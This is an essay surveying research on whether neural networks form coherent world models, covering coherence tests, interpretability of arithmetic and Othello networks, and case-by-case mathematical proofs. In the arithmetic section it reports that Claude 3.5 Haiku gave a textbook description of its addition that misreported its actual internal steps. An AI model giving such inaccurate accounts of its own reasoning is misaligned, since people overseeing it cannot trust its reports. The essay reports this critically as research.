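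To score a pair of rides, the tester lists the shortest continuations that are legal after the first ride but not after the second. For E and EE, the continuations of up to four moves on this list are EE, EWEE and WEEE. The tester then makes the same list from the model's answers. Recall is the share of the true list that the model also allows after the first ride but not the second. Precision is the share of the model's list that is legal after the first ride but not the second. If both rides end at the same junction, the true list is empty, so the model scores 1 for an empty list and 0 for any other.

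Two imaginary models show why both requirements are necessary. The first always allows both E and W, so it never treats two rides differently. Its compression is perfect, but its recall on distinction is zero. The second turns back only at the ends of the street. All its moves are legal, but it allows only E after E and only W after EEW. Both rides end at junction 2, so its compression score for this pair is zero. For telling E from EE, its list contains only EE, which gives a precision of 1 and a recall of one third.

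The second model also shows a weakness of these measures, because its answers might reflect a driving habit instead of a wrong map. A language model gives every continuation some probability, so the tester has to decide how small a probability counts as a refusal. Vafa and colleagues set the limit at 1% per move and also tried other rules.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and a street map with 4,580 junctions. They generated routes between these points in three ways: the shortest route, the shortest route under varying traffic, and random wandering. Each route consisted of the start, the destination and a series of compass directions. They trained a separate transformer on each set of routes, the largest of which had 91 million.

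By the usual standards, the models did very well. Nearly all of their top-ranked turns were legal. For pairs of starts and destinations that were not in its training data, the model trained on shortest routes produced a shortest possible route 97% of the time. The models did worse on the tests of coherence. In the last four columns, the researchers replaced each turn, at the given probability, with a random legal turn that still left a way to the destination.

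| Training routes | Compression | Distinction, precision / recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest training routes averaged about 40 steps, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, about a third of rides would have at least one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid.

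Training on shortest routes can explain some of the low scores, because the model doesn't learn to give weight to legal but roundabout continuations, and this lowers its recall. It doesn't explain poor compression, because the shortest way on from a junction doesn't depend on how the taxi got there. The model trained on random routes didn't learn to favor short ones, and its compression score was still only 0.50.

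Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that this last model's routes implied. Their program started with the real junctions and used real streets where it could, adding a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. As a control, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips in following a correct map don't explain the model's answers. However, the program added the false streets to fit the routes, and the network doesn't necessarily contain them.

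The navigation model trained on random routes still completed 97% of its rides when half of the turns were random, even though its answers fitted no possible street map. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* therefore overstates the result when it says that detours caused all the navigation models to fail.

### Board games and seating plans

Varied training also helped in Othello, where Vafa and colleagues tested two existing networks. The one trained on championship games did badly on both requirements, while the one trained on synthetic games did well on both. When the researchers forced unusual moves, the first network soon made illegal ones, but the second played almost perfectly. Champions avoid bad moves, so their games contain little evidence that those moves are legal.

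Language models also gave inconsistent answers to a puzzle about three people and three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leaves the same single arrangement as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3", so any further statement that fits the first must fit the second. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed all the seats, but it scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on recall for distinction. The best compression score among the eight models was 0.53. Three people can be seated in only six ways, so a solver could have been perfectly coherent by listing all six and crossing out those the clues excluded.

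Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that the results depend on the probability limit, so they look only at the model's preferred move. In their chess test, an attacker plays White, using legal moves chosen to make an illegal reply likely. All 24 networks they trained, each with 86 million parameters, made an illegal move under at least one attack.

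An ordinary test can miss many of the errors an attacker would find. When their networks trained on random games chose White's moves as well as Black's, with any illegal White moves corrected, they made an illegal reply in 42% of games after training on 500,000 games and in 17% after training on ten million. When an attacker chose White's moves, the rate fell only from 99.6% to 97.2%.

### Orbits and forces

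The tests so far check only whether a model's continuations are legal. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model uses the structure of a domain when it learns something new. Suppose a model learns from a few examples which rides on the four-junction street end near a café. If it learns in terms of places, it will give the same answer for E and EEW, because both rides end at the same junction. The paper's experiment used a similar street with five places, each given a random label. The transformer's preferred moves had all been legal, but on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfect), it scored 0.48 for treating rides to the same place alike and 0.68 for telling different places apart. An LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

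Vafa and colleagues take their main example from astronomy. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that grows with the product of the two masses and weakens with the square of the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses do not cover, such as falling apples. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on positions from ten million simulated sequences. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

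They then trained the network further to predict forces. For our own solar system, they gave it the correct force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with thousands of systems, they used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of the network's predictions and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass and did not include distance.

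As a control, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples, so a learner with the right variables could do the task. The control had an advantage because the network had to infer these variables from the orbits. A light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so the researchers included two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, but symbolic regression again did not recover the law from the network's predictions.

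Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on piecemeal heuristics and behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same further-trained network, and only the points differed. If the network's predictions follow no short formula, the regression may produce a different poor approximation for each sample. The result is therefore better evidence that the network had no simple law than that it used five different ones.

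The researchers also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions in five solar systems with ten force values each, without telling them that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although multiplying each force by the square of the distance gives the same number throughout a system. The models had certainly read about Newton's law, but they failed to apply it to unlabelled data. The test was small, and newer models have replaced all three.

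The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* points out that the main network was about ten thousand times smaller than the largest language models, so they may not share its failure. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to how the network received its data. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring positions were as unrelated as any others, and even after training the network represented space only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could hardly compute a force that depends on them.

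Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise in training to make the predictions stable. The network then fitted an ellipse and continued along it when it could use a long history, but represented forces when it could use only the most recent positions. A planet's last two positions show its current motion, and the force determines how that motion changes, so representing the force helps a network that receives little else predict the next position.

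The planets in the original simulation don't influence one another, so each follows an ellipse, and a network can predict its path without representing force. A network that fails the force test may therefore have learned Kepler's laws instead of Newton's. Vafa and colleagues test for forces anyway because scientists want models they can adapt to new tasks. But they acknowledge that their method can only test for an account that the researcher has chosen in advance.

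### Correct definitions, failed applications

Few subjects have exact states like those of a map, so Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare how a model defines a concept with how it uses it. They explain that exams work for people because a few well-chosen questions can reveal a consistent mistake. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. They call a set of questions a keystone if only a person who has understood the concept could answer all of them correctly. A model that passes a keystone but still misapplies the concept has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages of Russian legend.

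"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, produce their own, and edit given ones. In a separate test, each model wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept and later judged whether what it had written was an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then said that the word didn't rhyme.

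The original figures for classification and self-contradiction are twice the error rate, so that 1 means guessing. The table gives the plain error rates as percentages, and the first three columns cover only concepts that the model had defined correctly:

| Model | Classifying | Producing | Editing | Contradicting itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 | 30.5 |
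| DeepSeek V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 | 2 |

DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, hardly ever contradicted itself but applied concepts no better overall than DeepSeek V3. A model that misunderstands a concept the same way each time will give consistent but wrong answers.

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* criticises the doubled figures as confusing, though it wrongly halves those for producing and editing as well. Its more important objection is that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how often people fail the same tasks. So the study shows that a correct definition is weak evidence that a model can use a concept, but not that people are much more consistent. Some of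 the labels are also debatable, since the psychology examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

Newer models still make a related mistake. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 accepted definitions with an essential part missing. One definition said that a standby element starts when a failure occurs, but left out that the failure must be in the primary element. GPT-5.2 restored the missing condition in its reasoning but didn't check the definition against it, and rated the incomplete version as correct. These are individual cases, and the state-based tests above used small networks or models from 2025 and earlier, so we don't yet know how coherent the leading models of late 2026 are.

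### Inconsistent people and consistent tables

Many contradictions among a model's answers are strong evidence that it doesn't apply one correct account throughout a domain, but it may still have found some structure. For example, the taxi model trained on random routes told different places apart almost perfectly, although it often failed to recognise that two different routes led to the same place.

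People's knowledge has similar gaps. Someone who knows that California is west of Nevada may conclude that San Diego is west of Reno, although it is further east. This mistake doesn't show that they know nothing about American geography, and it matters only for particular questions, such as which way to fly from one city to the other.

But perfect coherence doesn't require insight. The four-junction street has 89 legal ten-move rides from junction 1. A program that stored all of them would pass both of Vafa and colleagues' requirements on rides up to that length, just as a full table of Nim positions is coherent. Their definition of recovering a map concerns only which routes a model allows, so it can't exclude such a program.

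Manhattan is also small enough for a table. Its 4,580 junctions form about 21 million pairs of current place and destination. A search program could compute the best next turn for each pair and store the results in roughly eight megabytes, while the parameters of the smaller taxi network take up about 350 megabytes. With a list of the streets, this program would pass both tests and find its way after every detour. It would do so without using the numbered grid that most of the streets form and many visitors rely on.

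A solver can pass even the test with forces without containing the law. The control method in Vafa and colleagues' orbit study was a kind of lookup table that stored only known cases and used the two nearest to predict a new one. Its predictions were accurate enough for symbolic regression to recover Newton's law.

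## Inspecting the computation inside networks

A network that stores every answer and a network that works the answers out can pass the same tests, including tests of coherence. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine how each network gets from the question to the answer. This is easier with a neural network than with a brain, because researchers can read and change every number in the network. But the numbers are hard to interpret, because even a small network contains hundreds of thousands of them and none is labeled.

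A network's activations are the numbers its layers pass on as it works. A probe is a small program that researchers train to read a fact from these activations, such as whether a square on a game board is empty. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activations contain that fact, though the network may not use it. In a causal intervention, researchers change some of the activations and see whether the answer changes. If they replace them with the activations for a different board and the network's moves then fit that board, the network uses the information.

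### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. 60 plus 70 is 130, which is one full turn and 17 more, so the answer is 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task, using 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 61 comes after 60.

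The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. An ordinary clock, on which 9 + 5 = 2, is enough to show the method:

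1. Each number becomes a point on a circle. An hour is an angle of w = 30°, so 9 lies at 270° and 5 at 150°. The network represents each point by its cosine and sine, which are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5.
2. The network combines the two points using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). Here this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The matching formula for the sine, sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb), gives 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is where 2 lies.
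3. Every possible answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which the network computes as cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). The score peaks where c equals the sum. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 hours, a single circle would leave little room for error, because the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong one 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles. On the first, adding one to a number moves the point by 14/113 of a full turn, and on the others by 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113. Only the right answer scores high on all five. If the circles had equal weight, the right answer would total 5 and no wrong answer would total more than about 2.6.

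Interventions support this account. The researchers replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer with formulas made of sines and cosines. The network's error rose by only 3%, and its accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five circles from the output made the error much larger, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

The researchers could then go back through training and follow the method as it formed. They measured the network's error with the five circles removed, which shows how well it does without the general method, and its error with only the circles kept.

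| Phase | Passes through the data | Error on training pairs without the circles | Error with only the circles | Error on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

In the second phase, the network still answered the training pairs correctly but relied less and less on memory. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which constantly shrinks all the weights during training. The general method needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, their networks never generalised.

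After 9,000 passes, the network had largely formed the general method, although a tester who saw only its answers would have taken it for a lookup table. Scores on new cases can therefore miss structure that a network already contains. But the researchers could compute their two measures only because they knew which circles the finished network would use. They could not predict when the jump would come.

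This network also shows that a system can use structure without being more compact than a complete table of answers or covering more cases. The table would have 12,769 entries, while the network's middle layer alone has more than 130,000 weights. The network has no input for numbers above 112, so it covers the same cases as the table.

### One task, several algorithms

Another network with perfect scores on the same kind of task may use a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Some networks used the method above, which the researchers call the Clock, and others used one they call the Pizza.

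The Pizza method also places numbers on circles, but then takes the midpoint between the two numbers being added. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies towards 7, and the midpoint of 11 and 3 lies towards 1. Since 7 and 1 are opposite each other, both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. Every other pair that adds up to 2 on the clock also has its midpoint on this line, and each of the other answers has its own line. The network finds the answer by checking which line is closest to the midpoint, like locating a piece of topping on a sliced pizza.

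The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, although the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 12. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The network that Zhong and colleagues examined compensated by using several circles, each with different pairs nearly opposite. It got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle, 91.4% with three and all of them with six.

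The two kinds of network give the same answers but score them differently. A Pizza network gives the right answer a lower score when the two numbers are nearly opposite on a circle, while a Clock network's score doesn't depend on how far apart they are. On each of the Pizza network's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. An outsider who could see the scores would therefore have had a clue to which kind of network it was, but only if they knew which pattern to look for.

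A network's design influences which method it learns. The Clock has to multiply numbers, which a transformer can do with attention. Attention is the mechanism that moves information between positions in the input. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which the other layers compute easily. When Zhong and colleagues gradually strengthened the attention, the networks switched quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and some seem to have used a mixture of both.

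Many networks used neither method in a clean form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect scores arranged their numbers in clear circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not decode. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks with different circuits still share one abstract algorithm. If so, whether two networks use the same method depends on how detailed the description is. Similarly, Levesque's books all add by columns but use columns of different widths.

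*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the circles that emerge in training to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some frequencies a lead. The paper concerns two-layer networks, so even for this simple task researchers are still explaining the smallest cases.

### Addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text, and may use less tidy methods. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on short problems such as 226 − 68. To find the parts involved, they ran the model on one problem, swapped in activations from another, and measured how much the answer changed. The parts they found accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it had solved correctly.

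Within these parts, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to produce the right answers to each kind of problem. Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron became active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of the numbers in that range. It takes several such rules to determine the answer. If one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers below 165, only 158 gets support from all three.

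Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into types of rules like these. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that type applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy stayed above zero because other rules still favoured the right answer. More rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support, so a shortage of rules usually wasn't the cause of its mistakes.

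The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a stored list nor a general algorithm. They also followed the training of one model, Pythia, and found that the rules accumulated gradually, with no change like the one in the modular addition network, where a general method replaced the memorised answers. But the researchers chose the types of rules after looking at the neurons, so they may have missed a principle that the rules share. The models also read numbers up to a certain size as single symbols, which makes it harder to learn addition digit by digit.

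*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59. It found a more orderly division of labour, with two paths working in parallel. One path estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and a memorised table to find that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. Like Levesque's pamphlet, this method needs only a small table of single-digit sums, but it replaces carrying with an estimate.

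When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which didn't match its internal steps. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learns to add separately from learning to describe addition, which it does by imitating explanations in its training text. A model can therefore give a mathematically correct explanation that misreports what it did, which is another reason not to rely on explanations alone to test understanding.

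The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't pose a sum, where a list of memorised sums would not have helped. It was active in a list of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. Replacing this entry with the one for 9 and 9 made the model predict 1998 instead.

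Other work on language models also finds circular representations. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, and proposes that they add with a version of the Clock. *A geometric calculator*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an addition module that works on several circles in parallel. For 6 + 8, the module computes the sum's remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4.

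These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A number's last digit gives its position on a circle with ten steps, and a helix combines such a circle with a direction for size. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 may be part of a circular method or one of many separate rules. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the models use circular patterns, but argue that these are only part of a larger collection of rules.

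Finding one mechanism also doesn't rule out another. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first inferred Texas and then Austin. It answered Sacramento when the researchers replaced its representation of Texas with that of California. They also found a shortcut that leads to Austin without the intermediate step. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published a selection of the successes.

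### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was each game's list of moves, such as C5 and D6, without the board. On new games, the move it rated most likely to come next was illegal 0.01% of the time.

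To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it could not have relied on sequences it had already seen. They then used probes to read the board from the network's activations. Their best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

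The researchers also changed the network's activations in each of 1,000 positions until the probe indicated a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the changed board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, against 2.68 without this change to the activations. The intervention worked just as well for boards that can't arise in a real game. The network therefore uses its representation of the board to choose moves, which makes this representation a simple world model.

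Li and colleagues had probed for whether each disc was black or white, and only nonlinear probes could read the board. A linear probe, which adds up the activations with fixed weights, got at least 20% of the squares wrong. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. The same activations therefore mean black on one turn and white on the next, which a linear probe can't take into account. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" got up to 99.6% of the squares right. Nanda and colleagues could also change a disc in the network's representation by adding a single set of numbers to the activations.

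A failed probe is thus weak evidence that a network lacks a representation, since the researchers may have guessed its form wrongly. Nanda and colleagues also found that the network does not always rely on the complete board. Towards the end of a game, it often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where it got the whole board right. They suggest that simpler rules are enough at that stage, when few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves.

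In 2024 the LessWrong post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reported evidence that OthelloGPT works out the state of the board using many independent rules, each for a small part of the board. Under one rule, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then the discs on B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors. Some neurons respond to the number of moves played so far, which helps because corner squares are never legal in the first few moves.

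The post's results are interim, and the researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used a different method to test again whether models represent the board internally. In some cases, models trained only on moves matched squares to their places on the board with up to 99% accuracy.

A network can represent the board correctly and still work it out with local rules, so the later findings don't refute the first one. Such rules can produce fairly coherent answers, since the network trained on random games did well in Vafa and colleagues' tests.

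### Looking ahead without a search program

The grandmaster-level chess networks described earlier choose a move without a search program, but they might still do some searching inside. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) looks for this in the network of Leela Chess Zero. It uses tactical puzzles that are hard to judge without considering later moves, and replaces the activations for individual squares with activations from other positions. Replacing the activations for squares where later moves of the solution would land had unusually large effects on the network's choice of first move. The network therefore represents future moves and uses them to choose its current move.

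This doesn't yet amount to a search, which would compare different lines of play. Jenner and colleagues tested only one line per puzzle and don't know exactly how the network computes it. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also presents evidence that the network considers several lines, though how it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

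The network may also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the network "forgets", where the right move appears earlier in the computation but is not the final choice. It attributes many of these failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead.

Claude 3.5 Haiku does something similar when it writes rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model wrote the first word of the next line. Lindsey and colleagues could change how that line ended by suppressing these features. They found words planned this way in about half of the poems they studied.

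In these cases, search and recognition are hard to separate. A chess network that seems to recognise the right move in one pass is partly working out what will happen next. Its look-ahead is limited because it has a fixed number of layers and can't spend longer on a harder position, whereas a search program can continue for as long as its user allows.

### When many rules amount to structure

A network can give perfect answers and still organise its knowledge badly. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares networks that draw the same picture, some produced by open-ended evolution and others by ordinary training. The drawings matched, but the trained networks produced them in a much more disorderly way. The paper calls the trained networks' representations fractured, meaning that a network handles one regularity in several separate pieces, and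 entangled, meaning that things that should be independent affect one another.

This could matter when the rules of a game change. Suppose two networks play Nim perfectly with heaps of up to seven objects. One adds the columns with a single mechanism, and the other has a separate copy of that mechanism for each of the eight possible sizes of the first heap. If the rules then change so that a player may take at most three objects per turn, Bouton's rule still works once the player replaces each heap size with its remainder after division by four. The first network has to learn this step once and the second eight times, although no test on the original game could have distinguished them. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can agree on everything observed so far and still respond differently to an intervention.

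Kumar and colleagues propose that ordinary training tends to produce such representations, and they question the belief that larger models will have better ones. This is a hypothesis, and networks that draw a single picture are weak evidence about language models. Claude's table entry for 6 and 9 is a small-scale counterexample, because the model used the same component for sums, citations and astronomical tables. Freeborn's suspicion that networks have a "fractured understanding" may therefore be right about some parts of a model and wrong about others.

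It is also unclear when many separate rules count as a single procedure. A reader of the Othello post pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves, with a few nested loops, becomes a long series of local checks when a computer runs it. If the computer made all the checks at once, an observer might see only unrelated rules. Another reader noted that the obvious way to follow an Othello game is to update the board after every move, which can take up to 60 steps, while the network has only eight layers. A large set of local rules may be close to the best method available to the network.

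The first reader suggested testing whether a short description could generate all the rules. Othello-GPT's rules for legal moves might well pass this test, while a stored list of random answers would fail. The post reports neurons that recognise, with high accuracy, about 90% of the 1,036 disc patterns that make some move legal. All 1,036 patterns follow from the one-sentence rule that a move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs.

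Llama's arithmetic is a harder case. The 3,200 neurons that matter most for addition handle most of the roughly 500,000 additions in which no number, including the sum, exceeds 1,000. That is far too few neurons to store a table of the answers, so the rules they implement must capture some of the structure of addition. But nobody has found a short description that generates these rules, and unlike column addition, they don't extend to larger numbers.

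Othello's rules can be described briefly, but the network may not contain such a description. Someone who knows how to trap discs can play on a ten-by-ten board without learning anything new. Othello-GPT would need new inputs for the extra squares and new neurons for their patterns, even though the moves it predicts on the standard board are almost always legal.

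## Case studies from mathematical proof

A written proof is easier to inspect than a network because every step is on the page. Some proofs work through a long list of cases, while others rest on a single idea. Since the 1970s, mathematicians and philosophers have argued about whether the long case-by-case proofs provide understanding. In 2026 the argument spread to proofs that AI models had found.

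### Colouring maps and splitting numbers

The four colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using more than a thousand hours of computer time. There are infinitely many maps, so they first had to turn the problem into a finite one.

Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. It can't contain a country with only three neighbours. Otherwise we could merge that country with a neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours, separate the two again and give the country a colour that none of its neighbours has. A slightly longer argument excludes countries with four neighbours. Every map has a country with five or fewer neighbours, but nobody found such an argument for five. Appel and Haken therefore listed almost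 2,000 larger groups of countries. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of these groups, and used a computer to show, group by group, that it can't contain any.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no person can survey the proof of the four-colour theorem. He argued that anyone who accepts the theorem relies on a kind of computer experiment, and that accepting it therefore changes what mathematicians mean by "proof". He compared this to Martians accepting a claim because a genius called Simon says he has checked it. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, and that being easy to survey isn't part of being correct. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the whole proof in a proof assistant, a program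 that verifies every logical step. Such checking has answered most of the worry about errors, but someone who trusts the program still has only a long list of cases to explain why four colours are enough.

Another proof by exhaustion concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 that satisfy a² + b² = c². In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split into two parts with no complete triple in either, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. The first claim is easy to check, since a successful split is just a list of 7,824 labels. Proving the second means ruling out all 2^7825 possible splits, and that number has more than 2,300 digits.

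Their program divided the problem into about a million parts by fixing where certain numbers go, and gave each part to a satisfiability solver. When a partial split led to a contradiction, the solver recorded a clause that excluded every other split with the same fault, so the program didn't have to try each split individually. The work took 800 processor cores about two days and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes.

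There is a partial explanation for why 7,825 is the limit. The number 7,825 is the longest side of seven triples, including 625, 7,800, 7,825 and 5,180, 5,865, 7,825. Every successful split of the smaller numbers puts the two shorter sides of one of these triples together in one part, and those of another triple together in the other part, so adding 7,825 to either part would complete a triple. But the only known explanation for why every split does this is the 200-terabyte proof.

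Heule and Kullmann defended such proofs in *The Science of Brute Force* (2017). They argue that "brute reasoning" would be a better name, because a solver that learns from its failures reasons about huge numbers of cases at once. Some true statements may also have no short proof, and people who accept only proofs that give insight would never know them. The same solvers check computer chip designs, where engineers mainly need to know that there is no fault. This is a good defence of the proof as a source of knowledge, though they concede that the proof may not explain anything. Heule and his colleagues also compressed their proof about 3,000-fold, to a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can rebuild it, but this does not make the result for 7,825 easier to understand.

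### Proofs that explain

An explanatory proof shows why a theorem is true as well as that it is true. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gave Fortune (2026) a simple example. You can refute the claim that 131 times 137 is four million by using a calculator to find the product, 17,947. Buzzard doesn't need the calculator, because two odd numbers can't have an even product. The same reason rules out an even answer for any other pair of odd numbers. He describes understanding a result as making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate it from the idea.

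In 1978 the philosopher Mark Steiner proposed that an explanatory proof depends on some property of its subject, and that we can see how the theorem would change if that property were different. The argument about the chessboard without two opposite corners passes this test. It depends on the missing squares having the same colour, so it works for any two squares of the same colour. If the missing squares have different colours, the argument fails, and dominoes can always cover the rest. Someone who had tried every arrangement with the two corners missing would know that dominoes can't cover that board, but would have to start again for another pair of squares.

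A correct proof doesn't always explain, but an exhaustive one can still lead to explanations later. In the 1990s Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use for oranges. He used geometry to reduce the possible arrangements to a finite list, and computers to compare them. Nautilus reports that the twelve referees gradually dropped out, leaving the journal "99 percent certain" that the proof was correct. Hales had been familiar with the proof for so long that it all seemed obvious to him. He then spent a decade on a version that a computer could check.

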